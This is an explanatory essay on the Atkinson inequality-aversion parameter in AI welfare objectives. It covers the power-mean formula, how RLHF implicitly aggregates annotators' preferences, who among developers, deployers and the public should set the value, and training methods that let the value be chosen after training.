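# Who sets the inequality-aversion parameter of a deployed AI system

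## What the inequality-aversion parameter is and who could set it

The inequality-aversion parameter is a number that sets how much more a gain to a badly-off person counts than the same gain to a well-off person. Economists usually write it as the Greek letter ε (epsilon), and Anthony Atkinson gave it its standard form in 1970, in work on income inequality. At ε = 0 everyone's gains count equally, and as ε rises, gains to the worse-off count for relatively more. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same parameter to train systems whose decisions help some people at the expense of others. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, call the choice of how egalitarian to be "an ethical question, to which there is no scientific answer", and if they are right, it matters a good deal who sets the parameter.

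*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare organisation with a limited budget that wants to train a system to decide, step by step, which beneficiaries should get the next intervention. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions. One policy might do most for older people, another for people on low incomes. The budget cannot cover both, so the organisation needs a way to score a policy that is good for some beneficiaries and poor for others, and the inequality-aversion parameter is used in that scoring.

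The obvious score is the sum of everybody's outcomes. As Hammitt (2026) points out in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, a sum of well-being ranks every division of the same total as equally good. This neutrality about inequality is itself a position on inequality. A system that maximises the sum will give five units to a person who already has twenty rather than four units to a person who has two. A developer (whoever trains the system) who adds up outcomes because adding is the default has still made that decision, which many people would reject.

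### The formula

A welfare function is a rule that turns the outcomes of several people into one score, so that options can be ranked. The sum is one such rule. The family that matters here is the power mean: raise each person's outcome to a power p, take the average, then undo the power. For n people with outcomes x₁ to xₙ,

W = [ (x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p), where p = 1 − ε.

Three settings have names. The utilitarian setting, ε = 0, gives the ordinary average, which ranks options for a fixed group of people exactly as the sum does. The Nash setting is ε = 1. The formula is undefined there because the power p is zero, but as ε approaches 1 the score approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n outcomes. In the max-min setting, ε grows without limit and the score approaches the smallest outcome in the group, so only the worst-off person counts. Writers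 often associate this setting with the philosopher John Rawls.

A higher ε gives more weight to small gains for poorer people. If one person has half as much as another, a small gain to the poorer person counts 2^ε times as much as the same gain to the richer one. The two gains count equally at ε = 0, while the poorer person's gain counts twice as much at ε = 1, four times as much at ε = 2 and thirty-two times as much at ε = 5.

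Notation varies across the literature. Kim and colleagues write the power as p, while Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, write it as α. Layard and Oparina use α for ε, so α = 0 is the utilitarian setting in their paper but the Nash setting in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, proves that only power means meet six conditions: the score rises when somebody gains and nobody loses, does not depend on who gets which outcome, changes continuously as outcomes change, ranks two options without regard to people who fare the same under both, doubles when everybody's outcome doubles, and equals 1 when everybody has 1. Adding the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, under which dividing a fixed total more equally never lowers the score, rules out values of ε below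 0.

These conditions are mild but disputable. In *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) also fitted a welfare function that weights people by their place in the ranking, which violates the condition about people who fare the same under both options. People who accept all the conditions can disagree only about the value of the inequality-aversion parameter, which the conditions don't determine.

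### Three plans for three people

Suppose a system must choose among three plans that affect the same three people. Plan A gives them outcomes of 10, 8 and 1. Plan B gives them 7, 6 and 3. Plan C gives each of them 4.

| Setting | Plan A (10, 8, 1) | Plan B (7, 6, 3) | Plan C (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0: average | 19 ÷ 3 = 6.33 | 16 ÷ 3 = 5.33 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 |
| ε = 1: cube root of the product | ∛80 = 4.31 | ∛126 = 5.01 | ∛64 = 4 |
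| Max-min: smallest outcome | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each plan comes first in one row. A ranks first when ε is below about 0.64, B from there to about 4.3, and C above that. Two people who favour ε = 1 and ε = 4 would therefore both pick B, even though they disagree sharply in principle, while two people at 0.6 and 0.7 nearly agree but would pick different plans. Choosing B shows only that a person's ε, if they have a consistent one, lies between about 0.64 and 4.3.

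Inequality aversion in this sense is different from wanting equality no matter how much benefit is lost. Heidari and colleagues give the case of two predictive models, M and N, that distribute benefits to five people. M gives everyone 0.8. N gives 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure that looks only at equality ranks M higher, although N reduces one person's benefit by less than 3% and leaves the other four clearly better off. A power mean ranks N higher at every moderate setting; ε would have to reach about 65 before M scored higher. At values that high, the score is practically the smallest benefit, so the worst-off person's loss of 0.02 outweighs the other four people's gains.

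### What the number depends on

A value of ε has no fixed meaning until someone decides what counts as an outcome and where zero lies on its scale. Doubling every figure in the table would leave the power mean's ranking of the plans unchanged, but moving the zero can change it. If the scale began ten units lower, adding 10 to every outcome, the plans would become (20, 18, 11), (17, 16, 13) and (14, 14, 14). At ε = 1, A would then score 15.8 and B 15.2, so the top-ranked plan changes even though ε does not. The formula also needs outcomes that are not negative, as Cousins notes, so someone must choose a zero for any system whose decisions can leave people with losses.

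A welfare function also requires comparisons between people. Hammitt observes that the utilitarian sum needs only comparable differences, so that one can say who gains more. A welfare function that favours the worse-off also needs comparable levels, because it has to identify who is worse off. This is fairly simple with income, but with satisfaction or health it requires assumptions that somebody has to make.

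Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to score a policy whose results vary from run to run. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 1. The first method scores each result and then averages the scores, so at ε = 1 the toss is worth √(9 × 1) = 3. The second averages each person's amount across the results and then scores those averages. Both people expect 5, so the toss is worth 5. A plan that gives both people 4 for certain beats the toss by the first method and loses to it by the second. Kim and colleagues suggest the first method when a single run matters, and the second when the policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate.

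All of these decisions come before the choice of ε, and in practice whoever builds the system will make most of them. Even a deployer or public authority with full control of ε could find that these earlier choices had already determined much of its effect.

### The value of money and the distribution of well-being

People often confuse two quantities that both give more weight to the poor. Income elasticity measures how fast the value of an extra pound or dollar to a person falls as their income rises. Aversion to unequal well-being measures how much more a gain in well-being counts when a worse-off person gets it, which depends on what people owe each other, or at least on what a decision maker thinks they owe.

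*Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023) gives an example from cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to compare a project's gains and losses in money. A project brings a corporate attorney $100 and costs a custodial worker $90, for an unweighted net gain of $10. If the attorney earns five times as much as the worker and the income elasticity is 1, an extra dollar is worth five times as much to the worker. The worker's $90 loss then counts as much as a $450 loss to the attorney, far more than the $100 gain, so the project fails. The analyst has only converted dollars into well-being and added up the results, with the inequality-aversion parameter, ε, still at 0.

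Acland and Greenberg call multipliers of this kind "utility-weights" and keep the term "equity-weights" for any additional concern for the worse-off. Hammitt multiplies the two to get the full weight on a person's income, which is the amount an extra dollar adds to their well-being times the value of a gain in well-being at their level of well-being.

Because the two multiply, different views can produce identical weights. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income (an elasticity of 1) and ε is 0, a person with half the income gets double the weight. The same is true if well-being rises with the square root of income (an elasticity of 0.5) and ε is 1. Nobody could tell from the income weights alone which view produced them. Layard and Oparina note that economists who find a curve of this kind over incomes usually attribute it to money being worth less to people as they get richer, an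 interpretation that makes the underlying welfare function utilitarian.

A developer who looks for a ready-made value of ε can therefore adjust twice for the fact that an extra pound is worth less to a richer person, or fail to adjust for it at all. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which concerns how the British government compares present and future costs, cites income elasticities of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0. If a developer used 1.3 as ε in a system that already scores outcomes in well-being, the system would make the same adjustment twice, once in converting money into well-being and again as if it were a matter of fairness. Setting ε to 0 in a system that scores outcomes in pounds omits the adjustment and treats a pound as worth the same to everybody.

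Values of ε do not carry over between kinds of outcome either, even when they all measure aversion to inequality. Layard and Oparina surveyed 2,068 British adults about gains in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, and found a median ε of 0.48. Robson and colleagues asked 1,101 Dutch adults to choose between health programmes, and found a median of 5.36 in their main analysis of the 472 who passed quality checks. These medians cannot be compared directly to judge how much more the Dutch care about inequality. The groups in the Dutch survey started with 62 and 74 years of quality-adjusted life expectancy, which are close in proportion, so even a moderate difference in weight requires a large ε. At 5.36, a gain to the less healthy group counts about 2.6 times as much as the same gain to the healthier group.

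If a system that distributes income used that 5.36, it would count a pound given to one person 41 times as much as a pound given to someone with twice their income. If the British 0.48 were used in the health case, the less healthy group would get only 9% extra weight. The people surveyed gave no sign of wanting either result.

Acland and Greenberg think analysts can estimate the value of money, but would leave equity-weights to decision makers who answer to voters. Hammitt doubts that the division is so clean. People's choices reveal how they rank things, but without strong further assumptions they don't reveal how much more one thing is worth than another, so estimating the value of money also calls for judgment. That objection seems fair, and it means that whoever does the "technical" part of the job also makes some of the ethical judgments.

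### Who could choose, and at what point

There are four points at which someone can set the value.

- During training, the developer can write ε into the objective, and the finished policy then reflects it.
- After training, somebody can adjust the system, either by training it further or because the developer built it to accept different values. One way to do the latter is to prepare a small set of policies that covers the range of ε.
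- At deployment, the organisation that puts the system to work (the deployer) can pick a setting for its own purposes.
- In use, the person who operates the system can change it from one task to the next.

The parameter can be set at the later points only if someone provided for that earlier. If training produces a system with one fixed policy, the deployer can only accept or reject it, so a developer who gives the parameter no thought still sets it for everyone who deploys or uses the system.

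The developer, the deployer or the user could set the parameter. So could the public authority that regulates the field or pays for the service, the people whose outcomes the system changes, or a vote or citizens' assembly. Any of these could act at more than one stage. For example, a health ministry could prescribe a value that developers must train in, or a range within which hospitals may choose. A citizens' assembly could do the same, or could only advise.

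One party can also hold several roles. In the programme that Kim and colleagues describe, the organisation's own staff train the policies and decide which one to deploy, so they are developer, deployer and probably user. The beneficiaries are the affected people and have no part in the decision as described. In a commercial setting, different parties usually hold these roles. One company trains the model, a second builds a product on it, an employee of a third operates it, and the results affect people who may never learn that a system was involved.

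Researchers have mostly passed over the question of who sets p. Kim and colleagues remark that much existing work takes the welfare function, and so the value of p, as given. The calculations require a value for p, but they work the same way whoever chooses it.

### Systems with no number written down

Most deployed AI systems, including chat assistants, have no explicit inequality-aversion parameter in their objective, settings or documents. Chat assistants still affect how people share things when they draft a holiday rota, suggest how a charity should divide its budget, or advise on who should get the larger bedroom. For systems without an explicit parameter, the question is what value their training or written rules imply, and who had the power to change it.

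Much of an assistant's training relies on human judgments. Annotators compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a single scoring model to all the comparisons, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree about values, the fitting merges their views by a rule that nobody stated, and so settles trade-offs implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that one cannot read the result as society's preferences if the annotators are a pool of contractors unlike the wider population.

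The link to ε is indirect here because training combines annotators' opinions about answers, whereas ε concerns outcomes for the people those answers affect. An annotator who prefers the clearer of two draft budgets may not have considered who loses under it. Written principles do not remove this difficulty. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a document is itself made by combining different people's principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

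Less visible decisions also play a part. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of an assistant that learns from past reviews of scientific papers. If the developer trains it on every available review, people who write many reviews get more influence over it, even if no one intended it, and these people tend to be senior researchers at well-known institutions. The course treats every such technical choice as a choice about whose preferences count, which is perhaps too sweeping for some of them but fits this one.

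One can estimate a system's implied value as with the three plans, by offering it choices and seeing which it makes. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such tests, in which people and language models had to divide goods. In one problem, only one division left everybody equally well off. It was the most common answer among people, at 32.6% of responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, gave it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models favoured efficiency, even when the researchers made the gaps between recipients much larger. This suggests that their implied ε is low, and lower than most people's, but the results don't provide a figure, and the models are now several generations old.

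A system may also have no single implied value. Depending on its training data, an assistant might protect the worst-off when it plans a rota but maximise the total when it divides a budget. People's answers don't always fit the formula either. Robson and colleagues had to set aside answers that no ε can represent, from respondents who preferred to take years of life from the healthier group even when the less healthy group gained nothing.

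## The case for one value fixed by the developer

Since the developer sets ε by default, it should arguably choose one fixed value deliberately for everyone. The strongest arguments for this are about the problems that varying the value can cause.

If the developer fixes one value, it can examine the trade-offs the system makes at that value before release. If the value can change, good behaviour at ε = 0.5 is little evidence about behaviour at ε = 5. OpenAI already tests its models against written rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026) present evaluations that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, the company's public description of how they should behave. Testers could check a model against a written value of ε in the same way, by giving it choices like the three plans above and seeing whether it picks the plan the value implies.

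A single value also treats people alike. Two patients with the same condition and prospects should not get different priority because their hospitals chose different values for the same system. This argument is strongest for a system with one purpose. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because a value that suits health can be absurd for income, as the Dutch and British survey figures showed. The developer would then have to fix a separate value for each kind of outcome.

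A fixed value also makes it clearer who is responsible for a bad result. If a deployer can change the setting, the developer can blame the deployer, and the deployer can blame the developer's default.

Finally, if the setting is adjustable, people who would gain from changing it will be tempted to do so. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that drafts a table of payoffs to the user and to the model before it replies. A provider can pause the assistant, edit the table and let it continue. When the provider charges by the amount of text instead of a flat fee, the edit includes that cost in the user's payoffs, and the assistant answers directly where it would have asked a clarifying question. This helps the user, but Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could use the same tool to steer users towards whatever is most profitable. Fixing the value in training keeps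 deployers and users from changing it, but doesn't protect against a developer with the same motive.

### Deriving a value from requirements

A developer who fixes a value has to justify it. Researchers who have tried to justify one usually state some requirements and then look for a formula that meets them.

GTAlign, the method of Zhu and colleagues, scores each reply on two measures. The user's welfare, U, depends on the quality of the answer (weighted 0.5), the length of the reasoning (0.3) and the length of the reply (0.2). The model's welfare, L, depends on quality (0.4), length (0.2) and how well the model carries out the prescribed reasoning (0.4). The training reward is √(U × L), which is the power mean at ε = 1. Zhu and colleagues justify this reward mainly on the grounds that it falls to zero if either side gets nothing, so training cannot ignore either side, and that gains to the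 better-off side count for less.

These reasons support any ε of 1 or more, not just ε = 1. Any ε above 0 makes gains to the better-off side count for less, and any ε of 1 or more makes the reward zero when one side has nothing. The geometric mean (ε = 1) is the lowest setting that does both. It is a weaker safeguard than it may sound, because the reward stays the same if the user's welfare halves while the model's doubles.

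The moral premises are that neither side may be left with nothing and that the model's welfare matters as much as the user's. The second premise is strange because L is a set of scores for good, short, well-formatted work, not a measure of anyone's well-being. The first would apply more easily to a system that divides something between two people.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on the plain average of U and L. The model trained on the geometric mean did better on all four sets of tasks, and beat the best alternative on each set by an average of 7.2%. They measured success by the geometric mean, which favours the model trained on it, but by their figures that model also scored higher on the plain average, for example 0.51 against 0.46 on mathematics problems. A model trained to maximise the plain average should not lose on that measure, so the geometric mean was probably easier to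 train on. This is useful for engineering but doesn't show how much weight a worse-off party deserves.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give a longer derivation. They want an AI agent to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing what those goals are. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has four effective options, or two bits of power. Choosing to count power instead of happiness or income is already a moral premise. The remaining steps, with the authors' parameter converted to ε and applied to the number of options, are these:

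| Step | Effect on the formula | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts alike, and more power for anyone is better | The score treats people symmetrically and rises with each person's power | Moral premise |
| People whose power stays the same make no difference to a choice | The score is built from a sum with one term per person | Moral premise, widely accepted |
| Moving bits of power from the strong to the weak is an improvement | ε is above 1 | Moral premise |
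| The same proportional change in options matters in the same way at every scale | The formula is a power mean | Mostly convenience |
| No gain to one other person makes up for taking away somebody's last choice between two options | ε is at least 2 | Moral premise |
| Take the lowest value that qualifies | ε = 2 | A further choice |

At ε = 2, the agent in effect tries to minimize the sum of one divided by each person's number of options. Someone with two options contributes ½ to this sum. If they lose one, they contribute 1, so the sum rises by ½. Another person who already has two or more options contributes at most ½, and their contribution never reaches zero however many more they get, so their gain cannot offset the increase.

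As Heitzig and Potham state it, the guarantee holds only against gains to one other person. If two others each go from two options to five, their shares fall by 0.3 each, or 0.6 together, which is enough for the agent to take away the third person's last choice. Protecting that choice against gains to n other people requires an ε of at least 1 + log₂(n + 1), which is about 21 for a million people. A developer who adopted ε = 2 for a widely used system because of this argument would get much less protection than it seems to offer.

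The value also hasn't been properly tested. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way without knowing where the human wanted to go. There was only one human, so no inequality between people could arise.

### Arguments for the sum and for the worst-off

Some researchers avoid choosing an intermediate value by arguing for one end of the scale. The best-known argument for ε = 0 is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that society ranks gambles the same way, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic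 Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on this theorem.

The earlier coin toss, which gives 9 to one person and 1 to the other, shows why. If the numbers are utilities, both people are indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 each. At ε = 1, scoring each result before averaging gives the toss 3 and the certain option 5, so the certain option ranks higher even though neither person prefers it. Averaging each person's utility before scoring ranks the two options equally, as both people do, but it gives the toss 5 even though both possible results score 3. A ranking by expected utility cannot place a gamble above all its possible results. Adding the utilities avoids both problems because the total is 10 in every case.

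Anyone who wants ε above 0 must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises, and people have reasons to reject each. Someone who cares about how lives actually turn out can prefer the certain 5s, because the toss is sure to leave somebody with 1. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for a good can be fairer than handing it to one person, in which case a gamble can be better than either of its results. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. Counting everybody equally requires another moral premise and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

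In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) make the population's average utility the target for training language models. They cite Harsanyi's theorem, acknowledge that welfare functions can be more general, and note that the additive form has predominated since 1955. This is reasonable for a technical paper, but a developer defending ε = 0 to the public would need to defend the theorem's premises.

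The argument for the opposite extreme lay behind MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues that is now an early reference point in a larger literature. The method inferred groups of annotators with similar preferences and trained the model to do as well as possible for the group it served worst. The reasoning was that a single scoring model fitted to everyone will favour the majority, and that satisfying more of the majority does not excuse serving a minority badly. The argument's moral premise is that no gain to others, however large, can outweigh any loss to the worst-off group, which few people believe when the loss is tiny.

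Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer maximises the sum but lets nobody fall below a floor. With the three plans above, a floor of 1 selects plan A, a floor of 2 or 3 selects B, and a floor of 4 selects C. They prove that, in their model, a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight only to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The floor could be what each person would get if the system chose at random, or it could limit each person's loss to a stated fraction of the most they could have gained. Setting the floor as high as possible gives max-min, with the sum breaking ties. A floor is probably easier to explain to the public than an exponent, but somebody still has to choose its level.

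### The rule inside ordinary preference training

Developers who never consider any of this still get a rule from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on pooled comparisons described earlier. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews work that treats such training as an unannounced voting system. The rule researchers most often find in it is the Borda count, which in an election gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. In training, an answer scores well if it wins a large share of its comparisons, whoever made them.

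Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as one that picks an annotator at random for each request and answers as that annotator would. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, each request works like a vote in which an answer's share of the votes is its probability of being given. The result requires that people's utilities fit a linear formula and that training requests resemble the ones users later send. It also assumes that the model answers in proportion to its fitted scores. Developers usually train further towards the highest score, which would push the model towards giving the majority's answer every time.

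A vote shows which answer people prefer but not how much they care, so the rule can favor a different answer than the sum of utilities would. Aouad and colleagues imagine that 70% of people slightly prefer one answer, worth 1 to them, while 30% strongly object to it. If the objectors lose 10, average utility is −2.3, and maximizing the sum would rule the answer out. But in the standard model of noisy choice, the majority picks it about 73% of the time and the objectors almost never do. It therefore wins about 51% of all comparisons, and the trained model ranks it higher.

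That answer is wrong at every ε from 0 upwards, because people who give extra weight to the worse-off have even more reason to protect the objectors than people who add up utilities. So the unannounced rule doesn't correspond to any value of ε, even a low one. Aouad and colleagues show that, under one common statistical model of the data, pooled training gives people less weight the more certain their choices are, until those who care most have almost no influence.

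They propose fitting the comparisons with a different method, the sign estimator, which recovers the ranking by average utility if tastes are distributed symmetrically around the average. In simulations with artificial annotators modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would still choose the unwanted answer in their own example, where the split is lopsided, because that answer wins most comparisons and the sign estimator follows the majority. So better fitting cannot fully replace information about how strongly people feel.

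It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, following a randomly chosen person achieves almost none of the welfare that adding up preferences by strength could. But they found only limited losses in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about the direction and differed in how strongly they felt. Voting also has the advantage that nobody can gain by misreporting a preference when annotators' choices are fully consistent. Under a rule that adds up stated intensities, people can gain by exaggerating.

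The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Pooled training and maximising total welfare each left some of them worse off than choosing between answers at random. A welfare floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a higher floor lowered it further. The loss came from protecting a small number of people. A developer who relies on pooled comparisons has chosen not to protect them, probably without knowing it.

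### What the leading developers publish

Two of the largest developers publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care comes closest to addressing distribution, since it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. But a model could satisfy that description whether it maximised total welfare or protected the worst-off.

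OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Companies that build on the models direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the company.

On January 21, 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its assistant, Claude, to have. Anthropic uses the document directly in training. Anthropic says in introducing it that it covers how Claude should be helpful to three "principals" (the company, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users) and offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values.

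An order of principals determines whose instructions count, but not how to divide gains and losses among the people a decision affects, many of whom are not principals. When a housing officer asks an assistant to rank applicants, the officer is the user, but the applicants have the most to lose. Rules about care or harm may protect them to some degree, but neither company's summary of its rules specifies how much one applicant's gain should count against another's loss.

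### A few employees and millions of people

The obvious objection is that a handful of employees would decide a moral question for millions of people who disagree about it. OpenAI seems to accept the general point. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a future in which control of AI is "concentrated in the hands of a few", and gives this as a central reason for having a Spec. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them. They add that pooled training already gives such power through the choice of annotators, and leave open who should decide.

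Defenders of a developer-set value can reply that the developer should publish the value and the reasons for it, including what the system counts as an outcome, where zero lies, and which steps in the derivation are moral premises. The developer should also show what the system would have done at other values, and who would have gained or lost. Many people who disagree about ε could then see that their disagreement doesn't change the decision, as with plan B earlier, and the rest would know what they were objecting to.

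This reply partly succeeds. Outsiders can find mistakes in a published derivation, such as a guarantee that protects someone's last choice against one other person but not against two. Zhu and colleagues make a similar case for their payoff tables, which an auditor can read, unlike a bias acquired in training. Publication also makes it harder for a developer to change the value quietly, provided it publishes the changes too.

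But readers of a published value can't change it. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes the constitution's statement that it will probably change in important ways, and asks Anthropic to at least consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change and say publicly if it overrides either. Even that would only give the public notice of a decision. The developer also chooses which alternatives to test and how to measure their effects, so it can easily make its chosen value look good unless outsiders can run their own comparisons.

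Publication therefore resolves the objection that the choice is secret, but not that the developer had no right to make it. Competition between developers is only a limited remedy, because the hospital or housing office picks the system, while the patients or applicants are affected by the parameter value it uses.

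## How a system can be trained so that the parameter is set later

A developer who doesn't want to fix the inequality-aversion parameter, ε, can build a system that accepts different values after training. Engineers have known for some years how to do this with simple weights. ε is harder to adjust because it applies to the total each person receives, while the system acts one step at a time.

### Why the next action depends on the past

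These systems learn by reinforcement learning. They act, receive a numerical reward after each step, and gradually change their policy to collect more reward. If their actions affect several people, each step produces a list of rewards, one per person. If the weights are fixed, the developer can multiply each person's reward by that person's weight and train the system on the sum. This works because the weighted total for a whole run equals the sum of the weighted rewards at each step.

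A power mean with ε above 0 can't be calculated by adding up daily scores. Suppose a system gives one unit to Ann today and one unit to Ben tomorrow. At ε = 1, each day scores 0 because one person gets nothing that day, so the daily scores add up to 0. But Ann and Ben end up with one unit each, which scores 1. A system trained on the daily scores would learn that neither gift was worth making.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a policy can need to consider what each person has already received. A system has one last unit to give to one of two people. If the first has received 10 so far and the second 2, the unit should go to the second, and if the totals are reversed, it should go to the first. A policy that considers only the current situation, and not the totals, must get one of these cases wrong.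 With fixed weights the problem never arises, because the person with the higher weight gets the unit either way.

The error can be large. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one of n people, picked at random, gets one unit. The system then chooses one person to leave out and gives everyone else one unit. A policy that records who got the first unit leaves that person out, so everyone ends with one unit and the score at ε = 1 is 1. A policy that keeps no record leaves out the right person one time in n. The rest of the time someone ends with nothing and the score is 0, so with ten people the average score is 0.1.

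The usual remedy is to add each person's running total to the system's input and to reward each step with the change it makes to the welfare score. With totals of 10 and 2, the score at ε = 1 is √20, or 4.47. Giving the last unit to the second person raises the score to 5.48, a reward of 1.01, while giving it to the first raises the score to 4.69, a reward of 0.22. Over a whole run these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so ordinary training methods work again. But the rewards are different for each ε, so a finished system can't be expected to change its behaviour to match a new value.

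### Averaging before or after scoring

In the earlier coin toss, averaging each person's outcome before applying the formula gives the welfare of expected outcomes, and applying the formula to each run before averaging gives expected welfare. The two are equal for weighted sums. For a power mean with ε above 0, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected outcomes, and it can be much lower.

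Fan and colleagues illustrate the gap with a lottery that gives two people either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance. The alternative is a sure but slightly smaller equal split, say 0.49 each. At ε = 1, the lottery's welfare of expected outcomes is 0.5, because each person expects half a unit. This beats the sure split's 0.49. But the lottery's expected welfare is 0, because one of the two people gets nothing in every run.

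Raising ε does not fix this. Both people expect more from the lottery than from the split, so the welfare of expected outcomes is higher for the lottery at every ε, including the max-min setting. Expected welfare is higher for the split at every ε above about 0.03. If the developer trained the system on the welfare of expected outcomes, someone could raise ε to the maximum to stop the system from leaving people with nothing, and it would have no effect.

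Researchers disagree about which score to use. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every run. Siddique and colleagues argue that only the welfare of expected outcomes properly guarantees fair treatment. Yet the step-by-step rewards in their method add up to expected welfare, so the method trains for a different goal from the one they state.

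The choice depends partly on whether a policy runs once or many times. But Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that one problem can involve several timescales. A worker who handles toxic substances can be harmed by a large dose in one day, the total over a month, or the average over years. In their simulated company of three workers and three tasks, each timescale required a different work schedule, and each standard method covers only one timescale.

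Expected welfare is also harder to maximise. Fan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best expected welfare at ε = 1, even when nothing happens by chance. They show that the task includes dividing indivisible goods, a problem already known to be hard. Items arrive one at a time, and the system gives each to one person. The welfare of expected outcomes avoids this difficulty because a half chance of getting an item counts as half an item.

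Training has to estimate the averages from a limited number of runs, and the formula turns errors in those estimates into a bias. For example, a single run of the earlier coin toss gives 9 to one person and 1 to the other, which produces a score of 3 at ε = 1, although the correct score is 5. Averaging many such single-run scores still gives 3. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a training method that controls this bias, and proves that the method needs only about four times as much data to halve the remaining error, which is the best possible rate.

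### The parameter as an input

The most direct way to make ε adjustable is a parameter-conditioned policy, in which one network takes the setting as an input and behaves accordingly. The approach comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of systems with several rewards at once. An early version was the Envelope algorithm, which Runzhe Yang and colleagues published in 2019 for linear weights. It trains roughly like this:

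1. Draw a set of weights at random.
2. Feed the weights to the network along with the current situation, and take the action with the highest weighted sum of predicted rewards.
3. Record the reward for each person or goal.
4. Adjust the network so that it predicts those rewards better.
5. Use the same recorded step again with other weights.

The last step greatly reduces the data needed, because the rewards an action produced don't depend on the weights. After training, a user can enter any weights and the network responds immediately.

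Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the largest weight to the worst-off. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives max-min, so the weights control inequality aversion much as ε does. The network still takes them as an input.

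They tested three versions on simulated tasks: protecting both sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. The second version added running totals to the input, and the third also let the policy choose randomly between actions. In the resource task, the policies' range of good trade-offs grew with each addition, from 16.9 to 20.4 to 24.4 on the standard measure. Envelope scored 17.5. The running totals seem to matter in practice as well as in theory.

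There is less evidence that the network handles settings it was not trained on. Siddique and colleagues tested three such settings in the otter task, with weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and got more balanced populations than Envelope did. But the Gini function always gives the larger weight to the worse-off, so the first and third are the same setting.

A developer could use the same method for ε, drawing a value, feeding it to the network and rewarding each step with the change in the power mean at that value. Since ε has no upper limit, the developer would have to rescale it, for example to 1/(1 + ε), which runs from 1 at the utilitarian setting to 0 at max-min. Most practical experience is with weights, though. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many existing methods rely on linear weights even when their designs look quite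 different.

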